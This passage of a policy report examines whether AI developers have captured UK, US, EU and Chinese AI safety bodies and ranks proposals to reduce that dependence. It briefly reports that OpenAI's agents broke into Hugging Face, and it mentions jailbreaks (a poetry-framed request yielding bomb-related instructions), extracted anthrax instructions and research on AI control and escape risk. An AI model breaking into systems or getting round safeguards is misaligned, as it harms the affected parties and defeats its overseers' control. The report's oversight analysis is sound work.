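Business comments contained less technical evidence than other comments, which suggests that companies weren't overwhelming officials with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university or civil society comment of the same length cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work, but 64% of their citations to their own research were to papers that hadn't been peer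 reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

The researchers conclude that public comments alone probably aren't a means of information capture. That seems right for capture by overloading officials with information, but the study can't rule out capture through selective information. A developer can write "our engineers have found this test impractical" without citing anything, and officials may still believe it because they can't check. The study's business group also includes every kind of company, most of which don't build leading models. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

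An agency may cite a comment without changing its rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups in order to reject them, which helps a rule survive in court. How often companies appear in official documents is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

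### The UK institute

The UK institute shows good signs of independence in its testing. It runs its own tests, and by May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had examined, according to The New York Times. It also chose to study some subjects that developers hadn't settled among themselves. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that no developer was using AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model acts against its operators) when the institute began to study it, so the researchers had to simulate the defences with one team and attack them with another. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving doesn't say that the institute's work caused this, but a body that took its agenda from developers is unlikely to have chosen to study safeguards that none of them used.

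He also says, in a post that invites people to apply for his job, that he saw many cases of technical research informing important policy choices. Most of these happened behind the scenes, so outsiders have only his account of them.

The financial evidence doesn't suggest that companies captured the institute through rewards. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Someone hoping to profit from the job would have looked for a way to keep the shares.

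The institute's findings may harm developers less than they appear to. If every leading model has serious gaps, no company loses customers to a safer rival. Reporters from The New York Times watched the testers extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, and agreed for safety reasons not to name it. That was responsible, but it also spared one developer very bad publicity. The Times did name OpenAI as the company whose newest safeguards were broken in about six hours. Few other published results have singled out a developer unfavorably.

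The institute does worse on openness. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so developers see work that their critics can't. Rost notes that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to let the institute test a model before release. Journalists revealed the 2023 refusal to hand over model weights. Officials then decided that their tests didn't need the weights. They may have been right, but a captured body would also have adjusted its plans to fit what companies were willing to give.

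The institute can't block a release or require a developer to change a model, so Rost gives it his lowest rating, "failing", for the ability to correct or stop an AI system. He rates its accountability "adequate" because it publishes evaluations and answers to a parliamentary committee. He rates the EU's AI Act lower on accountability, as "strained", despite its legal powers, partly because it relies so heavily on self-assessment. He made these ratings before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

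The institute's lack of power is evidence of capture only if companies brought it about. The government said from the start that the institute wouldn't be a regulator, and no public document shows developers asking for that. The same test applies to the topics the institute lost. Rost writes that bias, discrimination and wider social harms fell outside its remit after two changes of mandate in 15 months, but ministers made those changes and announced them openly. The narrowing was also only partial, since in 2025 the institute published a study showing that chatbots can sway people's political opinions.

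The evidence quite strongly supports the view that companies have informed the institute rather than captured it on safeguards and hacking, where the institute can check what companies tell it. The evidence supports neither conclusion on training methods and in-house use, because outsiders can't see what companies told the institute or what they left out.

### The US center in 2026

The US center is harder to judge because it now shows several signs of capture, most of which originated with the White House.

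A week after President Trump signed his June order on AI testing, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models while they put the order into effect. Summarising the report, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. In August, the White House said it had finished the testing framework the order called for. The pause may have begun as a temporary measure, but ABC News reported in November that the center had still not resumed publication.

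The White House was already involved in running the center by then. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. That was around the time that Collin Burns lost the directorship. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told The Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. The head of NIST was filling in as director.

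Outsiders have also failed to get the rules of the new testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

These facts fit two explanations. Under industry capture, the center goes easy on companies because companies influenced it or the officials above it. Under executive control, the president's staff run the center for their own purposes, which may or may not suit the companies.

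| Fact | Capture by industry | Control by the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Officials halted the center's public reports | Possible: it hides awkward results, but also reports that companies liked | Strong fit |
| Staff report informally to the White House | No direct evidence | Strong fit |
| Burns lost the job over his ties to Anthropic | Poor fit | Strong fit |
| The center has $10 million a year and OpenAI wants it to have more | Poor fit | Fits neglect better than control |
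| The government made Anthropic withdraw two models | Poor fit | Strong fit |
| Trump narrowed the June order after calls from technology leaders | Strong fit | Partial fit: he made the decision |
| Companies saw the framework's details and the public didn't | Strong fit | Strong fit |

The publication halt deprived American companies of some useful publicity, even though it appears to benefit developers. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which responded to the halt in June, praised the center for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and for publishing research on serious security vulnerabilities. A center that served American developers would have kept publishing reports like those. The letter also complimented the center's staff as a trusted resource for the country's top AI companies, a description that fits a service provider better than an overseer.

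The clearest evidence against industry capture came that same month, when the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security, and the company disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta (2026), *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) called the move unprecedented. More than two weeks passed before the Commerce Department was ready to let the models return (Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). An industry that had captured the government wouldn't have allowed this, though the order could have benefited Anthropic's rivals. No source suggests that a rival asked for it.

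ABC News reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, a request that is harder to interpret. A developer may want a competent federal tester because a good result would reassure customers. It may also prefer a voluntary center to a regulator, or hope that a strong federal body will discourage states from passing their own laws. Any of these motives could explain the request, and a bigger budget would help the center check OpenAI's claims whichever applied.

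Moving the center into the White House can also give technology executives a more direct way to influence it, if the president listens to them. The Associated Press reported that some critics worry that officials might alter or mute the center's findings out of deference to the industry. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. So far, no one has reported that the center changed a finding after a company complained. Such a change would be the best evidence that industry had captured the center itself, but the halt makes outsiders much less likely to learn of one.

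The record therefore shows executive control of the center rather than industry capture. Company influence on the president's own decisions is much better documented, in both the narrowed order and the September accord that Mark Zuckerberg drafted. These are the closest any government in this comparison has come to letting companies write the policy. But Trump had already favoured a hands-off approach, so some of what looks like industry influence may be what the elected government wanted, as with the offshore drilling agency before the Deepwater Horizon spill.

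### Brussels and Beijing

In the EU, companies had more access than anyone else but won only part of what they wanted. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. Two of their interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision exempting it from the AI Act's requirements. The Act still covers general-purpose models, and Mistral later signed the Code of Practice. The Code's drafters dropped discrimination from the list of risks that developers must test for, but kept outside evaluation despite the industry's objections.

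That mixed result suggests that the drafters considered companies' input without deferring to it. The AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are another sign of independence. But the Office hasn't yet imposed a fine or published an evaluation that a developer disliked. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to say whether companies have captured the Office.

The idea of capture fits China least well, because the state sets the aims of the rules and companies probably influence only the technical details.

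### The missing comparison

Defenders and critics of company input largely agree on the facts and differ over what to compare them with.

Defenders of company input say it has been valuable compared with governments getting no help. Testers found flaws that developers then fixed, and officials learned what a model could do while there was still time to act. Former company researchers brought skills that governments couldn't have quickly trained their own staff in. No one has identified a case in which the UK institute or the US center helped a developer release a dangerous model by wrongly judging it safe.

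Critics argue that governments would be better off if they could demand by law the help that companies now give voluntarily. Neither Britain nor the United States has a dedicated law that can make a developer submit a model for testing. In the critics' view, companies have given enough access to make voluntary testing look adequate, and each useful result makes compulsory testing seem less urgent. This could happen without corrupt officials or false statements, and it would explain why companies cooperate so willingly with testers who embarrass them. But critics would have to show that legislation was likely and that successful cooperation stopped it, and both governments had other reasons to avoid new rules, such as the hope of economic growth.

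Without any company contacts, these bodies could still have learned a good deal about weak safeguards and about the abilities of models already on sale. Anyone can attack a released model. The New York Times reported that academics in Italy recently got one to give bomb-related instructions by writing the request as poetry. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so government testers can study those models closely without asking permission.

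Without company help, the UK institute would have known much less about unreleased models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, so the institute could not have published first-hand findings on the model's hacking abilities without the company's consent. It would also have lacked the versions of closed models without safeguards, which let testers measure what those models can really do. Company help has added the most in these two areas and the least on training methods and in-house use, which governments still know little about.

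Europe may soon provide a rough test of whether compulsory access would have revealed more than voluntary testing has over the past three years. The EU can now order access to the models that the UK institute tests by agreement. If European testers find serious dangers that the UK institute missed or did not publish, the critics' case will look much stronger. If the two sets of findings are similar, that would favour the defenders, unless the EU's small team had access but lacked the skill to use it.

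## Proposals to reduce dependence on company expertise

Most proposals for making government AI safety bodies less dependent on developers would give them something they lack: skilled people, money, computing power, or access to models and company records. Others would assign part of the work to independent evaluators. Few proposals address more than one of these needs. Even if a body could offer the salaries it wanted, for example, developers could still refuse to give it access to a model.

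### People

Von Knebel argues that regulators should compare their salaries with those in the private sector and raise pay for specialist technical posts until they can compete. Congress already lets the SEC and the federal bank regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service scale so that they can hire from the industries they supervise.

Raises that still leave salaries well below company levels might be enough, since the UK institute already recruits good people for a fraction of what companies pay. Giving 50 of its technical staff another £200,000 a year each would cost £10 million, about 15% of its budget. At the US center, giving 50 people a raise of $200,000 each would use up the whole $10 million.

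Ministers would have to explain why a model tester earns far more than the prime minister. They could limit the raise to posts that the body has tried and failed to fill. Higher pay might also attract recruits with fewer doubts about the industry than those who now accept a large pay cut. That risk seems worth taking for a body that can't fill its posts, but less so for one that can.

To hire faster, US agencies can get special permission to skip parts of the normal competition when qualified candidates are scarce. This costs almost nothing, and speed matters because a recruit's know-how goes out of date during a long wait to start. The normal competition exists to prevent favouritism, so an agency that skips it should at least publish whom it hired and from where.

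Training takes longer, but the knowledge stays when one person leaves. Singapore rotates civil servants through private companies and brings industry staff into government in return. Canada plans to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. Von Knebel warns that such temporary arrangements can increase dependence unless visitors have an explicit duty to teach permanent staff. A civil servant who spends a year at a developer may also come back with its outlook. Universities and testing nonprofits are safer places to send people, but they can't teach anyone how to train a frontier model.

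Von Knebel suggests limiting the revolving door with a cooling-off period of at least two years before regulators can work for a company they oversaw. He cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office. The main objection he gives is that the ban would put off good recruits.

For AI testers, that objection is very strong. The ban would cover almost every company where a tester could do similar work, and after two years away the tester's skills would be badly out of date. A government could pay people during the ban, but at the institute's top salary that would cost £290,000 per departure. If the problem lies in the final year, a narrower rule would largely solve it. US law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. A testing body could also bar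 departing testers from contacting former colleagues for a few months, and keep the two-year rule for directors and advisers, who are easier to replace.

Divestment rules are cheaper, but they remove only the financial conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth's share sales show that they can work for a wealthy investor. An engineer whose savings are mostly in one company's shares may face a large tax bill for selling them, although US officials who have to sell can ask to postpone the tax.

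### Money

A bill before Congress could give the US center a more secure budget. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced the bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would write the center into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate vote.

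An industry levy would make developers pay for their own oversight. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. A 0.1% levy on that quarter's revenue would raise $17 million, more than the US center receives in a year. If revenue stayed at that level for four quarters, the levy would raise $68 million from a single company. The center would then have about as much money as the UK institute, counting its present budget.

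The companies could easily afford the levy. A stronger objection is that the regulator would come to depend on them for money as well as knowledge. American drug companies pay user fees that fund a significant part of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. Von Knebel notes that approvals became faster under this system and that more drugs were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons. The fees may have made reviewers more lenient, but the system also set deadlines for reviews, and reviewers may have missed dangers because they were rushed. Either way, the agency negotiates those deadlines with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees, which gives the companies a regular say in how their regulator works.

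The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress decides how much it may spend. A reactor owner who resents an inspection still has to pay. Because owners cover the commission's costs, they have good reason to lobby Congress for a smaller one, but they can't bargain with the commission itself over how it spends their fees.

An AI levy could copy the nuclear model, with a compulsory rate fixed in law and a budget set by the legislature. It would need a reserve, because perhaps half a dozen companies would pay most of it and one bad year at any of them would cause a shortfall. A levy also would not reduce executive control, which has been the US center's bigger problem in 2026. The White House can stop the center from publishing whether its budget is $10 million or $78 million.

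Some of the money could go to critics. The Canada Energy Regulator pays nonprofit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and attend its hearings, and von Knebel recommends doing the same for AI. This would help academics and civil society groups that can't afford to take part now. Officials might prefer to fund agreeable critics, so someone outside the safety body should award the grants.

### Rights to test and inspect

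Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. Five months earlier, the company had given the institute access to Mythos. More money or better engineers would not have given the institute a right to see the new model.

British MPs had already begun to ask whether AI companies should face legal requirements. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister that month whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and what reporting rules covered such incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions for the companies, including whether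 they should decide for themselves which models need independent testing or be required by law to have models tested before release.

A useful law would have to cover several things that developers now control. It would require them to tell the institute about a new model both before releasing it and before using it heavily in-house. It would entitle testers to a minimum number of days and to the versions they need, including one without safeguards, and it would penalise developers for false answers. The EU's AI Office already has many of these powers.

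A developer could respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. That threat is more credible against Britain than against the whole EU market. Britain could reduce that threat by accepting EU test results and offering its own in return, so that a company would face one set of tests instead of two. A British law also couldn't override American export controls like those that took two Anthropic models offline in June.

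Developers might also voluntarily share less with a body that can punish them, as McCarty's model of regulation predicts. The EU's early experience is mildly reassuring, because companies there still talk informally with officials who can fine them. Britain could also give the legal powers to a separate regulator and keep the institute as its technical adviser. The regulator would then have to rely on the institute's judgment, but both would work for the public.

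Developers who refuse outside testers access to their models usually cite trade secrets and the risk of theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends standard levels of access, with standard controls for each. Testers would get only the access and data that a particular test requires, for a limited time. A matrix matches each kind of access to its risks, so that a developer can't cite the danger of handing over model weights as a reason to refuse a much less risky kind of access.

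A developer's security team wants a log of everything a tester does so that it can detect theft, but testers don't want the developer to see their questions. An independent custodian could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of a leak. Developers would have to trust the custodian, but they already trust outside firms with their financial accounts.

### Incident reports and employees

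Under a reporting duty, officials learn about failures they didn't know to ask about. The duty requires little of a company when nothing has gone wrong, and California and New York already have one. But a company that writes a report after the event can choose what to include. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late unless companies also keep records as events happen and someone truly independent checks them. For example, investigators could find the warnings about MCAS in Boeing's internal papers because someone had written them down, but they found them only after two crashes.

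Companies may object that compulsory records would discourage engineers from voicing doubts in writing. A law could reduce that risk by punishing concealment but not honest mistakes.

Kwon and Casper described a circular problem in which regulators need inside information to know what inside information to demand. Employees can help because an engineer knows which tests the company ran and which results worried people. A law could extend whistleblower protection like California's to anyone who answers an approved evaluator's questions. Companies would worry that an evaluator who works for several developers might carry secrets between them, so lawmakers could limit the protection to answers given to evaluators with a legal duty of confidentiality. The law would still depend on employees' willingness to talk about a company that may be paying them millions.

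### Public computing power

A government body with its own computers could run a model without rate limits and without the developer watching. The UK institute already has priority access to Britain's public computers and would need only a fraction of their time. That access is enough for it to start testing models with published weights immediately.

Governments cannot test the leading closed models on public computers without the models' weights, which developers refused to give Britain in 2023. A developer might agree to bring the weights to a secure government site for a few weeks and remove them afterwards. This is plausible because the US center's agreements already allow testing in classified settings, but a model that needs thousands of specialised chips is difficult to move.

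A cheaper option is for governments to have their own secret test questions. In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models in selected areas on data that nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret questions lose their value if they leak, so NIST will have to keep writing new ones.

### The evaluator clearinghouse

If governments can't hire enough experts, they could supervise private ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out how this might work in the United States. The federation, a policy research group, objects that developers now test their own models or choose the firm that does. It would change this in four ways:

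1. Congress creates a federal clearinghouse, and the government directly oversees the firms that audit AI.
2. Auditors need accreditation, for which they have to meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which give new auditing firms a steady source of income.
4. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit, so the developer doesn't choose.

The assignment rule does the most to protect independence. Suppose two of ten accredited auditors are lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one every time, but with random assignment it would get a lenient one in 20% of audits. Random assignment also helps the other eight auditors, who can report a serious flaw without fearing that the developer will hire someone else next year.

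The federation compares its plan with company accounting, where private firms audit the books and an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms. Credit rating is a more worrying precedent. Von Knebel recounts how the three big agencies lobbied for an official designation that kept competitors out, and he holds the resulting oligopoly partly responsible for the 2008 crisis. Accreditation could similarly protect the first AI evaluators to qualify from competition. The federation's plan to fund new firms is a sensible answer if those firms can meet the standards.

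Opt-in fees are the weak part of the plan because a developer with something to hide won't opt in. The government could refuse to buy models that haven't been through the clearinghouse, which would pressure companies that want federal contracts, but this would have less effect on models that a company keeps for itself.

The federation prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But its clearinghouse would answer to the same government, and the White House's treatment of the US center shows how quickly a government can silence a testing body. Assigning auditors at random would help, because a fixed rule gives political appointees less room to interfere.

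In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation group METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that AI is ready for auditors. An accountant checks a company's figures against accepted rules, but Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI model might try to escape human control, and that AI companies don't make standard claims that anyone could verify. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can debate it, because safety standards can't develop from judgments that nobody else can inspect.

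This is a good reason not to treat an auditor's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to wait, because an auditor can already check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it says it ran and reported all the results.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has had some of the deepest access that any outside evaluator has described. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and that being independent means not owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

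METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, which it needed mostly to analyse the data.

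The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised the team. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't see the evidence that persuaded METR of the headline figure in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. The published evidence includes an analysis of benchmark scores, which puts the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

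The access still produced valuable findings. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to publish this disagreement suggests that it remained independent of the company.

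METR also negotiated better terms for the November assessment than for an earlier, lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the earlier review, although it neither did so nor cut anything. In the November assessment, METR had the right to tell the public that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

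Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had answered that question with a flat "No" in September. METR has few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison fails because a bank can't send its supervisor away. The published findings suggest that METR is more independent in its judgment than Gyges thinks, but he is right about Anthropic's power over it. METR's dependence closely resembles that of the UK institute, because in both cases the company controls the access, the internal information and some of the computing.

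Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for an unredacted copy of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. White refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urges Congress to subpoena the full report.

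METR took no money from Anthropic, but the public still couldn't see the evidence because Anthropic controlled publication. Debates about evaluators usually concern who chooses and pays them, not who controls what they publish. Byrne's request suggests a fix that the clearinghouse plan would also need. A law could let companies keep real trade secrets out of the public version of an evaluation while requiring evaluators to give the complete version to a government body. Anthropic says it worries that rivals would benefit, but giving a confidential copy to officials who know how to protect secrets would be much less likely to help them than publication.

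### Bills in Congress

No federal law yet licenses AI evaluators. The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced with bipartisan support on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, and would replace differing state rules with national ones.

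In August the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face break-in he also wanted to add rules on containing models. The bill was still a proposal in mid-October, when Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

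Under Anthropic's draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their work. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

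The reporting duty would be a gain because the government would receive some findings regardless of the developer's wishes. The other measures are weaker. Officials would learn from registration who the evaluators are, but they could turn away incompetent evaluators or those with conflicts of interest only if a licence were required. The payment rule prevents bonuses for good results, but evaluators would still face the more ordinary pressure of wanting next year's contract.

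Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the text. Anthropic called the part on overriding state laws "not precise enough", so the promise may not cover the rules on evaluators. If Congress adopted the draft, others would inspect Anthropic under terms that Anthropic had written.

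### What would change soonest

Government bodies could first be more open about their existing arrangements, because this needs no new law or money. The UK institute could start publishing which developers had refused to give it a model, and what access it had for each test. Regulators could disclose their meetings with companies just as quickly, as von Knebel proposes. The proposals below are ranked from fastest to slowest, based on rough estimates of how long each would take.

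| Proposal | Earliest effect | What it would change | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish refusals, access terms and meetings | Weeks | Outsiders could see how dependent a body is | The dependence itself |
| Higher pay and faster hiring | Months | Skilled people and fresh know-how | Access to unreleased models and company records |
| Better terms for embedded evaluators | Months | Knowledge of training and in-house use | The company's power to end the access |
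| Protection for employees, and wider incident reporting | A year or more | Officials would learn what to ask about | Problems that nobody inside has noticed or will discuss |
| Compulsory levy | A year or more | Budgets, and through them staff and computing | Access, and political control of the body |
| Legal right to test and inspect | Two years or more | Access that doesn't depend on consent | The skill to use it |
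| Evaluator clearinghouse | Several years | Who chooses the evaluator | Secrecy, and developers that don't opt in |

Ranking the proposals by size of effect would produce quite a different order. A legal right to test models would rank first in Britain, where the institute has the staff to use it and was recently denied access to a model. Hiring would do more in Brussels, where the right already exists but there are only 36 people to exercise it. The US center also needs money and staff, but neither would help the public much until officials let it publish again.
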